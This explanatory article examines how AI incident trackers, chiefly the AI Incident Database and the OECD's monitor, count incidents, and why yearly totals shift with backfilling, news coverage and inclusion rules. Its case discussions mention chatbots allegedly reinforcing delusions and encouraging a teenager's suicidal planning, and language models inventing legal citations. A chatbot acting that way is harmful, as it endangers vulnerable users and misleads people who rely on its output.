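# Counting AI incidents: the rising figures and the disputes over what counts

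## The trackers and the rising figures

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or nearly does, such as when a robotaxi injures a cyclist or a scammer clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her mother. Several public trackers collect such events, mostly from the news, and journalists and policymakers quote the yearly totals as evidence of how much harm AI does. The best-known total appears in the AI Index, the annual statistical report of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the 2026 edition, *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reported 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed under 100 until 2022.

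Stanford HAI takes the count from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, human-edited archive that opened in 2020. The AI Index also prints a series from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), an automated tracker run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both trackers depend on the press but have little else in common, and their numbers mean quite different things.

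### How each tracker makes a number

Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, to the AIID. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the term "report" for such a source. If the archive already holds the event, an editor attaches the report to the existing record, so a second newspaper's story or a later lawsuit doesn't raise the incident count. If the event is new and meets the database's criteria for inclusion, the editor opens a new incident ID with a short neutral description, and the count rises by one. By May 2026 the archive held 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Incident numbers had then reached about 1,470, or roughly four reports per incident.

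The AIID defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. It says "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not investigate each claim themselves. An issue is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack would be an issue, and issues are not included in the incident count.

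AIM uses Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model processes the summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article in an event and gives the event the most common label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Finally, a model compares the new event with the ten most similar ones on file and decides whether to merge them. The OECD says this process yields around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, and does not reconcile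 the two figures.

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment, or disrupts critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. This category is broad enough to include a bank chief executive's warning in Sydney that AI might eliminate jobs and destabilise society, which the live page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) lists among the hazards for September 2026.

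AIM and the AIID also classify near misses differently. Police prevented a school attack that an Argentine 15-year-old had used ChatGPT to plan, and AIM filed the case as a hazard. Under the AIID's rules, that kind of outside intervention can make an event a near harm, which counts as an incident.

AIM's numbers are much larger. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month moving average of 326. The January count alone is higher than the AI Index's figure for the AIID in all of 2025. At the average rate, AIM would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AIID's figure. Stanford HAI's link to the AIM data filters for incidents only, so hazards do not explain the gap.

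### Why a year's total keeps moving

The AIID files an incident under the date of the event or, failing that, the date when harm first occurred, not the date when an editor created the record. Each old event that editors add later, a practice known as backfilling, therefore raises the total for a past year. The AI Index acknowledges in a footnote that the numbers change continually, including those for past years, and may not match the database's current ones.

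Comparing successive editions shows the size of the effect. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, reported 123 incidents for 2023. A year later, Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, reported 233 for 2024 and called that a 56.4% increase, which implies that the 2023 count had risen to about 149. That is about 26 incidents, or 21%, more than first published.

| AI Index edition | Latest year | Rise on the year before | Count for the year before |
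|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 123 (for 2023) | 32.3%, as printed | about 93, implied |
| 2025 | 233 (for 2024) | 56.4%, as printed | about 149, implied |
| 2026 | 362 (for 2025) | 55.4%, computed | 233, as printed |

The 233 for 2024 in the last row looks odd because it is exactly the number Reuel printed a year earlier, although the editors had since added more events from 2024. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for November 2025 to January 2026 lists 108 new incident IDs, seven of them dated 2024. Stanford HAI probably carried the old figure over without a recount, although deletions may have offset the additions.

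If so, the two percentages that readers are likely to compare, 56% and 55%, measure different things. The 56% compares a fresh count for 2024 with a revised count for 2023, while the 55% compares two fresh counts. Using fresh counts for both years, the rise from 2023 to 2024 was 89% (from 123 to 233), and growth then slowed considerably in 2025. If revisions have since raised the 2024 count by the same proportion as the 2023 count, it would be near 282, and the 2025 rise would be 28%. That would understate growth, though, because the 2025 count has had less time to be revised. None of these figures is the true growth rate, and the difference between 28% and 55% comes entirely from which 2024 count is used.

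The AI Incident Database is still adding old incidents. On its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page, two neighbouring records have reports dated 16 September 2026. Incident 1690 concerns a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, whose arrest for tracking his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader made the local news in October 2022. Incident 1691 concerns a man who stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich on 1 October 2024. The Kansas case is part of the database's ordinary backlog. The Zürich delay seems to have a different cause. The attacker's use of ChatGPT to plan the stabbing came out in press coverage of the indictment, almost two years after the attack, so editors could not have logged it earlier.

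The 362 for 2025 is also out of date. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for May to July 2026 covers 148 new IDs, all created after the AI Index came out in April, and at least 37 of them concern events of 2025. Barring later mergers, these additions alone raise that year's total by a tenth. Some of them came from one editor's research. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, looked more closely at the local press, and then searched older coverage, which led to about fifteen Kosovo records, six of them dated 2025. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country or period, since they partly reflect what the editors happened to research.

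The pace of editing also affects the count, since more editing hours would put more incidents on file even if the amount of harm stayed the same. The AI Incident Database (AIID) logged 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), then 108 in the following quarter and 148 in the quarter from May 2026. A small organisation does this work by hand, on what McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, calls a tight budget. It is a little surprising, then, that Stanford HAI justifies its choice of the AIID by its "stable incident records", because the annual totals plainly are not stable, though the individual records may well be.

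### Two possible breaks in the series

In November 2024, AIM switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for sorting events. The OECD writes that it is re-annotating the earlier records with the new method, but it has not announced that the work is complete. The AI Index chart of monthly AIM incidents from 2020 to January 2026 does not mark the change.

It is therefore still unclear whether the change breaks the series, and finishing the re-annotation might not settle the question. The OECD describes the work as covering incidents and hazards "collected prior to November 2024". Read literally, this means the new models re-examine only what the old classifier accepted. They would remove false alarms from the early years but would not recover events that the old classifier had wrongly rejected, so the counts for the early months would stay too low. This problem doesn't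 affect comparisons among recent months, including the peak of 435 and the average of 326, which both fall well after the change. It does affect the long rise since 2020, which Stanford HAI relies on when it writes that both databases show "a consistent and sharp increase".

The other break is between editions of the AI Index. The 2023 edition took its incident trend from a different archive, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), according to the contents list in Ngo's *Technical AI Ethics* (2023). Reuel switched to the AIID in 2024 and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote, as a similar database. The charts since then use AIID data all the way back to 2012, so the switch does not distort the trend within any of them, but figures from the 2023 edition do not belong in the same series as later ones.

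### What the rise consists of

The AIID's total combines incidents involving self-driving cars, chatbots and forged videos, which have not all followed the same trend. Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, written for TIME in January 2026, breaks the total down by type of harm. It uses a tool from Simon Mylius and colleagues at MIT, in which a language model classifies the harm in each incident from the reports about it.

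Malicious use grew most, with reports of people deliberately using AI to do harm, chiefly through scams or disinformation, rising eightfold from 2022. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content-moderation algorithms were among the systems that appeared most often in the database. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video, meaning synthetic footage of real people, have outnumbered those involving all three other systems combined. Incidents in which users come to harm through their own interactions with a chatbot also rose, though they made up a smaller group. Booth mentions delusions that ChatGPT seems to have reinforced.

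Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. The drop in misinformation is compatible with the growth in disinformation because the classification puts deliberate campaigns in a separate category, malicious use.

Booth notes that nobody had fully validated the tool. The MIT team has since begun to test it, and *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with human experts on the same task. The exact multiples deserve some caution until there is a firm error rate, but the general direction is easier to believe because the AIID's own editors see it too. Atherton grouped the 148 records from May to July 2026 by hand, and the two largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence operations (25). Together they make up about a third of the records, though the Kosovo research inflates the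 political share.

The 55% rise therefore reflects criminals taking up cheap tools at least as much as any decline in the reliability of AI systems. In a deepfake scam, for example, the software usually does what its user wants. The count could keep rising even if AI systems became more dependable.

### How the figure travels

The AI Index has included caveats about both the size of its incident count and the trend. In 2026 Stanford HAI warned that hand-editing makes additions slow, that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases, and that some regions may be underrepresented, all of which suggest that the true number of incidents is higher than the published count. Reuel's editions also gave reasons the rise might be overstated. In 2024 Reuel wrote that tracking and reporting improve as awareness grows, so counts for earlier years may be too low, and in 2025 that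 familiarity with AI may itself be driving more reports. The 2026 discussion of the incident count includes no such warning, although Atherton told Booth that same winter that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

Our World in Data, a widely used statistics website, republishes the series every year with caveats. Its *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) says that the count is probably too low, especially where media coverage is thin, and that figures for past years may change. It omits the warning about improved reporting, as did the previous version, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), although the AI Index still carried that warning at the time. The word "controversies" in both titles comes from the name of AIAAIC and is probably left over from the years when the AI Index used that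 archive.

Other outlets include fewer caveats. Stanford HAI's web summary of *Responsible AI* (2026) gives AIID's figures of 362 and 233 without any, and a Stanford HAI news piece on the previous edition put the 233 under the heading "A Jump in Problematic AI". The trade site Help Net Security, in *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, repeats both AIID figures and AIM's 435 and attributes the growth to the wider presence of AI systems, but omits the revisions and the gaps in coverage.

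The wording also gets stronger as the figures are repeated. Atherton and McGregor write of alleged harms that implicate an AI system, and they caution editors that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data write of cases in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused" harm. Wanyoike's *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024* (2025), published in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, defines the incidents as harms or near-harms "caused by AI in the real world". It calls the climb to 233 a "dramatic rise" that points to growing problems with deploying the technology safely.

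## How news coverage shapes the count

A yearly total can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI systems are. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three quantities that every raw count mixes together: how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use ends in harm, and how likely it is that someone notices and reports the harm. McGregor, who co-wrote the AIID's editorial guide, is one of the paper's authors, so this warning comes partly from the database itself. In symbols,

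$$N = E \times h \times p$$

where *N* is the number of recorded incidents, *E* is exposure (the amount of AI use in which the harm could occur), *h* is the number of harms per use, and *p* is the capture probability, the chance that a harm that occurred ends up as a record. The trackers publish only *N*.

The invented figures below illustrate how little we can infer from *N* alone. Suppose people use an AI service a billion times in a year, ten in every million uses cause harm, and a database records 2% of those harms, or 200 incidents. In each of the other rows, the database records about 310 incidents the following year, a 55% rise like the one in the AI Index.

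| Scenario | Uses | Harms per million uses | Total harms | Capture probability | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 billion | 10 | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| More harm per use | 1 billion | 15.5 | 15,500 | 2% | 310 |
| More use | 1.55 billion | 10 | 15,500 | 2% | 310 |
| More coverage | 1 billion | 10 | 10,000 | 3.1% | 310 |
| Safer systems, triple the use | 3 billion | 5 | 15,000 | 2.07% | 310 |

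An increase in coverage alone adds no harm. In the last row, use has tripled and each use is half as dangerous, so total harm rises by half. Coverage, use and the danger of each use are all unknown, so anyone who knows only the count needs two more measurements to tell which row describes the world.

Exposure to AI has certainly grown. According to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the share of firms that have adopted AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, a factor of 2.3. Over the same period, the AIID's count rose from about 149, as revised, to 362, a factor of 2.4. The match is probably a coincidence, since adoption rates don't measure how heavily firms use AI and leave out scammers. Still, growing use could plausibly explain much of the rise in the count.

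The equation works best for one kind of harm at a time. A total like 362 combines many kinds of harm, each with its own capture probability, so it can rise when harm shifts from kinds newspapers ignore to kinds they cover. The growth of deepfake video since 2023 may have had some of this effect, because a forged clip of a celebrity is easier to turn into a news story than a biased moderation algorithm.

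### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that determine the probability that a database captures an incident. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must attribute it to AI. A record of it must exist and survive. The record must reach a person who discloses or reports it, a database must pick up the report, and the event must fall within that database's scope.

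Their example of an event that the trackers will probably miss is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. Applicants see only their own rejections, so detecting the harm requires comparing many applicants. People who notice a pattern may blame the bank's policies rather than a model. The lender holds the evidence and has little reason to publish it. No single victim can afford to sue, and no journalist takes up the story. Even if a local newspaper covered it, an AIID contributor would have to find the article, and an editor would have to identify a specific enough event in it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

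A fatal crash of a self-driving car gets through the same filters easily. The harm is obvious, people immediately suspect the car's software, a regulator investigates and publishes, and reporters are already covering the crash. Much smaller harms can also get through when they involve famous people. On 1 December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed fake photographs that prompted dating rumours about two South Korean actors, and a fake image of an Egyptian actress looking ill.

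Small differences at each filter become large ones overall because the probabilities multiply. Suppose one kind of event has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance. The first is recorded 53% of the time and the second 1.6% of the time. The first is about 34 times as likely to be recorded, although it is less than twice as likely to pass any single filter. Real filters won't have equal odds, but they tend to favour the same events. Events with poor, remote or non-English-speaking victims are less likely to pass several of them.

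This bias matters a great deal for comparisons between kinds of harm, but less for trends. If the database captured 2% of the incidents of a given harm every year, its count would be far too low but would grow at the right rate. The accuracy of the 55% rise therefore depends on whether the share of incidents captured has risen or fallen.

News coverage can also inflate AIM's count directly, because the monitor can count a harm several times if it stays in the news. Mengesha and colleagues report that AIM processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a lawsuit or long feature that appears weeks after an event as a second incident. The OECD's merging step should catch some of these duplicates, but the researchers found many more in AIM than in the AIID.

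### Who finds the stories

The AIID depends on a small group of people to find its articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held in March 2025. Almost all the reports came from English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events. Most submitters had sent in a single report, but a handful had sent in hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former AIID editors. About a year later, Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an article they happened to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to cover the foreign press.

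A few editors submitted many of the archive's reports, and their interests can affect what it contains. Seven incidents, for example, concern ShotSpotter, a product that helps police locate gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that the focus on police systems partly reflects these editors' preferences.

Better searching raises the chance that an incident is recorded, as Atherton's research on Kosovo did. That chance may also rise for AIM, since the OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions to its news sources.

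Lapses in collection lower the count. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project on the AIID's blog, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute the low intake of reports in 2022 to limits on data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. This makes 2022 a poor base year for the eightfold rise in malicious use that Booth reported. Reports from 2022 that were added later may have closed some of the gap.

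Richards and colleagues decided not to use the number of reports attached to each incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, as a measure of public interest, although the AIID's founders had expected it to serve as one. A single prolific submitter often collects most of the articles on an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that collecting stops when new articles no longer add anything interesting or when time runs out. The number of reports may therefore depend as much on how much time one volunteer had as on the public's concern.

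### Do the counts follow attention?

The OECD describes AIM as a "media discourse monitor", and its figures can be used to check roughly whether incidents are outgrowing AI news in general. In a talk at AAAI, a large annual conference of AI researchers, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their rate relative to all AI-related events "remains stable". On the monitor's live page, the OECD says incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The two statements may refer to different periods, but neither suggests that harm is taking up a growing share of AI news.

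If incidents make up a steady share of AI news, the count rises because there is more AI news to find them in. That fits the view that counts follow attention, but it fits growing use just as well, since a technology that more people use will generate more stories of every kind, including stories about harm. Total AI news is also a poor denominator for judging safety. AIM logs perhaps 10 to 30 incidents and hazards a day out of about 1,000 AI events, so more than 95% of the total is other news. A boom in stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the incident share even if AI were no safer.

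The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and some come and go. A shrinking share doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If a theme goes from 20 of 100 records to 40 of 300, its count doubles but its share falls from 20% to 13%.

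A survey of organisations does not depend on news coverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes one, conducted with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025, which covers several regions but not China. In both years, 8% of organisations said they had had AI incidents. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and Stanford HAI concludes that the number of incidents increased.

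The rest of the distribution makes that conclusion doubtful. The share with one or two incidents fell from 42% to 29%, but the share with ten or more also fell, from 11% to 8%. Taking the midpoint of each bracket, and counting "ten or more" as ten, gives an average of about 4.1 incidents per affected organisation in 2024 and 4.2 in 2025. If the organisations in the top bracket averaged fifteen, the increase disappears. The numbers are also small. CBOT's *The New Priority of the Agentic Age*, a software vendor's blog post, puts the survey at approximately 500 organisations, so 8% is about 40 of them, and a 20-point change among those 40 is a difference of eight organisations, which could easily be chance.

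The survey offers little sign that AI went wrong for more businesses in 2025, when the AIID's total rose by more than half. This doesn't refute the AIID's count, because companies report what they notice in their own operations, while much of the AIID's growth has come from scams and political deepfakes aimed at the public. Companies may also fail to detect incidents or prefer not to admit them.

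News attention may inflate the counts, but it also fades. Journalists usually won't cover the five-hundredth chatbot to invent a legal case as they did the first. Chen and colleagues found that robot incidents were among the most prominent in the AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018, and that coverage of them then declined significantly as journalists turned to topics such as predictive policing. They interpret this as a change in journalistic focus, though their data can't rule out that robots caused fewer accidents.

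If news outlets stop covering harms that have become routine, the capture probability falls as those harms become more common, and the undercount grows. In the invented example, if total harms tripled to 30,000 while the capture probability fell to about 1%, the count would rise by only 55%. For harms that have become widespread, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and platform data instead of incident reports.

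Both effects probably occur, but for different harms. A new kind of scam may attract more coverage per case in the same year that an older kind attracts less. The direction of the overall error is therefore unknown and could change from year to year.

### Borrowing from public health

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with disease reports, which arrive late and depend on how many people get tested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemiological methods to the AIID. The database is filled from news stories, but it can also lead to new ones. The paper describes how a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud a "default business model" and how, four days later, a Guardian headline cited a "study" that found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

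The first of their model's three corrections is for reporting delay, which averaged 170 days for incidents involving autonomous vehicles. If past records show that only half of all events reach the database within three months, the model roughly doubles the count for the latest quarter. The second correction is for exposure, measured for vehicles in miles driven. For deepfakes, where nobody counts uses, they substituted the number of users who had starred eight popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight.

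The last correction is for attention. For deepfakes, the model uses worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public interest. In outline, it fits

$$\log(\text{expected count}) = \log E + a + b \times \text{search interest}$$

and treats whatever the fit leaves unexplained as a signal of underlying risk. Taking logarithms of $N = E \times h \times p$ shows the reasoning, because it turns the product into a sum. Search interest stands in for the capture probability *p*, so what remains should mostly reflect *h*, the harm per use.

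The paper then divides each series into phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". This method can be tested on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision. From 2019 to early 2025, the AIID's monthly incidents barely correlated with the state's collision reports (0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for a lag). The phases assigned to the two series matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

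This is strong evidence that counts based on media reports can fail to track actual events, but the comparison isn't entirely fair to the AIID. The AIID series includes Teslas and a few incidents outside California, which the paper excludes only at a later stage, while the state's figures include many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span 74.

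In the years with mileage data, the raw AIID count was flat and incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the recorded incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the per-mile rate may not have changed.

They conclude that no such model is adequate alone and that panels of experts should interpret its output. To show how, they read the AIID's reports themselves and identified turning points: the arrival of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise in California, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. Two of these matched periods that also stood out in the statistics. But they already knew the industry's history, so the exercise shows that the method is possible, not yet that a panel would interpret an unfamiliar case correctly.

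There is no official register of deepfakes to compare the counts with. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the adjusted counts jumped about a year earlier, in March 2022, and stayed high for 43 months. The result held under changes to several of the model's settings. The paper cautions, however, that the result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, because GitHub stars are a weak measure of how much people use them.

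The model uses searches to correct for attention, so it also subtracts some real harm to the extent that harm drives those searches. People search for "deepfake" when newspapers write about deepfakes, but also when a forged video has fooled someone they know.

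## Which events qualify as AI incidents

The last of the six filters is scope. An editor decides whether each story that reaches the AIID describes an AI incident, so a looser or stricter rule would change the yearly total even if the same events occurred. Atherton and McGregor set out the current rules in the second version of their guide, dated October 2026. Stanford HAI published its figure of 362 before that, but the new version draws heavily on practices that editors had developed earlier.

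### Five questions and a but-for test

To open a new incident, an editor must be able to answer yes to five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events? A general risk or trend is not enough.
2. Is there an identifiable AI system? The exact model may be unknown, but the source must establish that AI played a part.
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Did the event do harm, or come close to doing so, in a way that was more than a nuisance?
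5. Is there enough evidence? A single source will do if it backs up the main facts, but the editor must be able to describe any remaining doubt without speculating.

A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users doesn't qualify as an AI incident because it doesn't meet the harm requirement. A leak of employee data from a company's AI programme doesn't qualify either if badly set access controls caused it, because AI was the programme's purpose but not the cause of the leak. The harm doesn't have to be grave. A court filing that a lawyer later corrects, an unjustified account suspension or a narrowly avoided collision can qualify, and each counts as one incident, just as a death does.

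Editors judge cause with a but-for test, asking whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If not, they consider the system "implicated", even if people or other technology contributed more.

The words "in substantially the same way" make this test fairly easy to pass. Suppose a fraudster switches from forged emails to cloned voices and steals the same amount from the same number of victims. Without AI, the thefts would probably still have happened, but by email, so the voice scams pass the test. The incident count rises even though the harm stays the same, because the test identifies harms in which AI played a real part, whether or not AI added to the total harm.

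Earlier papers from the database's editors word the test more strictly. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) mentions a requirement that the incident would not have occurred without an AI system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) similarly refers to harm that would not have occurred without the system's behaviour. These may be shorter statements of the same rule, so the difference in wording is weak evidence that editors have become more lenient.

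McGregor and colleagues also describe a case where the test works poorly. The AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors held the reports back until someone could document a Palestinian whom the software had misidentified. They could instead have treated the system's mere existence as a harm to privacy and to the right not to suffer discrimination. But soldiers at a checkpoint might impose similar harms without the software, so the event could fail the test's causation requirement. Cases like this were one reason for creating the separate category of issues.

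### Why the database records allegations

The short definition that McGregor and colleagues proposed in 2022 included the words "alleged" and "implicated". They wanted a definition that could work with incomplete information and under both voluntary and mandatory reporting. The editors rely on news stories, court papers and other public documents, and have no power to demand a company's logs.

Paeth and colleagues argue that even such a power would leave gaps. A company may never have logged what its system did, or someone may have destroyed the logs. Nobody can observe whether a harm would have happened without the AI, either, so a database that required certainty on that point would hold very few incidents.

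The editors therefore record what the sources allege and indicate any doubt in the title. While a lawsuit is pending, they write "allegedly" or "reportedly". If a company admits an event but disputes that it caused the harm, they state the event as fact and qualify the claim about the cause. If a regulator or court formally finds a violation, they can state that in the title too. After a settlement without an admission, they still call the wrongdoing "alleged". When people dispute whether a video is synthetic, Atherton and McGregor suggest a title such as "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated".

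This system is sensible for anyone who reads the records, but it doesn't help someone who reads only the total, where an incident with "allegedly" in its title counts the same as one that a court has confirmed.

Sometimes later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for instance when a forensic report turns out to be a forgery. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise the record to show the uncertainty, and to consider reclassifying or removing it if they can no longer support the claim. Removing a record would lower the total for a past year, just as backfilling raises it. But someone has to notice the new evidence first, and newspapers rarely give a correction as much space as the original story. The guide's priorities for auditing old records include overconfident titles, weak dates and duplicate entries, but not systematically rechecking whether AI was involved.

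### Deepfakes and other misuse

The AIID includes deliberate misuse, so a system can be implicated without malfunctioning. In one example from the 2026 AI Index, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly in March 2025 about swindlers who used deepfake videos to pose as him online. Stanford HAI recounts that some of his fans, mostly older women, sent money, and one nearly divorced her husband and planned to cross the country to meet the impostor. The video software presumably did what its users wanted, but without it they could hardly have shown the victims a moving, talking Jin Dong, so the case passes the but-for test.

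A deepfake qualifies as an incident only when someone uses or distributes it in the real world, with a documented harm or near harm. A video that circulates to defraud investors is an incident, while a deceptive image from a laboratory demonstration is usually an issue. A scam can count as a near harm before any money moves, for example if a bank employee stops a victim who is about to make a transfer.

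The database normally excludes clearly labelled parody. For AI-generated political memes, attack images and campaign advertisements, the editors look for a specific use of the material and a documented bad consequence for a person, an institution or the political process. Being misleading or offensive isn't enough to qualify. A false video of a candidate that leads to an official complaint would count.

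These rules keep a lot of minor political content out of the total, but they also make the total depend on how the target reacts. If two candidates are targeted by equally false videos and only one files a complaint, an editor may find a documented consequence only in that candidate's case.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Under the AIID's rules, editors count a chatbot's false or offensive answer as an incident only if there is something more, such as a user's reliance on the answer, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury. When a lawsuit concerns a suicide after months of troubling conversations with a chatbot, the death easily meets the threshold for harm, but whether the chatbot contributed to it is much harder to establish.

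Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February. His death and his long use of the service's chatbots are documented, and the complaint quotes from his conversations with them. Garcia alleged that the product was defective and caused his death.

In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge did not find that the chatbot had caused the death. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would support a case in law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial, so no court tested the evidence on cause. The settlement is poor evidence either way, because companies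 settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity. Under the AIID's rules the incident stays in the count, and the word "allegedly" should stay in its title.

The dispute over cause is more explicit in a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

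Even if OpenAI's account of his history is right, it doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused his death. A person can be at risk for years and still die because of something that happened in the final months. The chat logs don't settle the question in the parents' favor either, since they show what the chatbot wrote but not what he would have done without it. The but-for test requires only a probable answer, and reasonable editors could disagree about what is probable here. They can still record the case, because the definition of an incident requires only an alleged harm and a plausible role for the system.

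### Cases where AI's part is thin or unproven

In other cases the harm is clear but AI contributed little, or perhaps nothing. A police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, tracked his estranged wife using a camera network that reads licence plates automatically. Atherton and McGregor's definition of AI covers perception and pattern recognition, so a plate reader can qualify. The case also passes the but-for test, because an officer working alone could not have watched so many roads.

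Still, his main wrong was abusing his police access. Looking up a former partner's address in an ordinary police database would be a very similar abuse, but the AIID would not count it. Few people reading a headline about rising AI incidents would think of a license plate reader.

One of the AI Index's examples is a weaker case. Under the heading "AI-Assisted Website Impersonation and Consumer Fraud", Stanford HAI describes fake online shops that copied the American fabric retailer Joann after it filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. Shoppers paid for goods that never came, and many later found that criminals had their card details. Stanford HAI links the case to AI by citing cybersecurity experts, who note that new tools can clone a website in minutes and produce dozens of versions. AI could therefore have built the shops, but Stanford HAI gives no evidence that it did, and fraudsters were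 copying shops long before these tools existed. Judged on this description alone, the case should fail the AIID's second question.

Courts have faced the same problem with invented legal citations, and their rulings vary in how firmly they blame AI. New Mexico's highest court attributed invented police testimony in a murder appeal to ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Ohio's supreme court suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had been dishonest about citing four cases "hallucinated" by AI, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Trackers can classify these cases easily because a court has named the cause.

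Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that in *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief, struck them out and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain their origin, but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that section of the brief. The court made no finding about where the citations came from.

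Axis Intelligence, which runs a separate tracker of language model failures, listed the case anyway among 48 documented incidents. Its entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but gave "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. Including the case broke Axis's published rule, which excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Part of Axis's screening relies on a model that must produce an exact quotation from the document, but Newsroom America points out that a quotation can be genuine without supporting the category assigned to it.

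The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI was absent, either. Language models are known for inventing cases, so suspicion is reasonable, and an earlier Nebraska case gives reason to treat such denials with some caution. In March 2026 the same court called a divorce brief by the Omaha lawyer Greg Lake "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026) reported that Lake had denied using AI, although 57 of his 63 citations contained errors. He later admitted in an affidavit that he had used it, according to the legal site Divorce.law.

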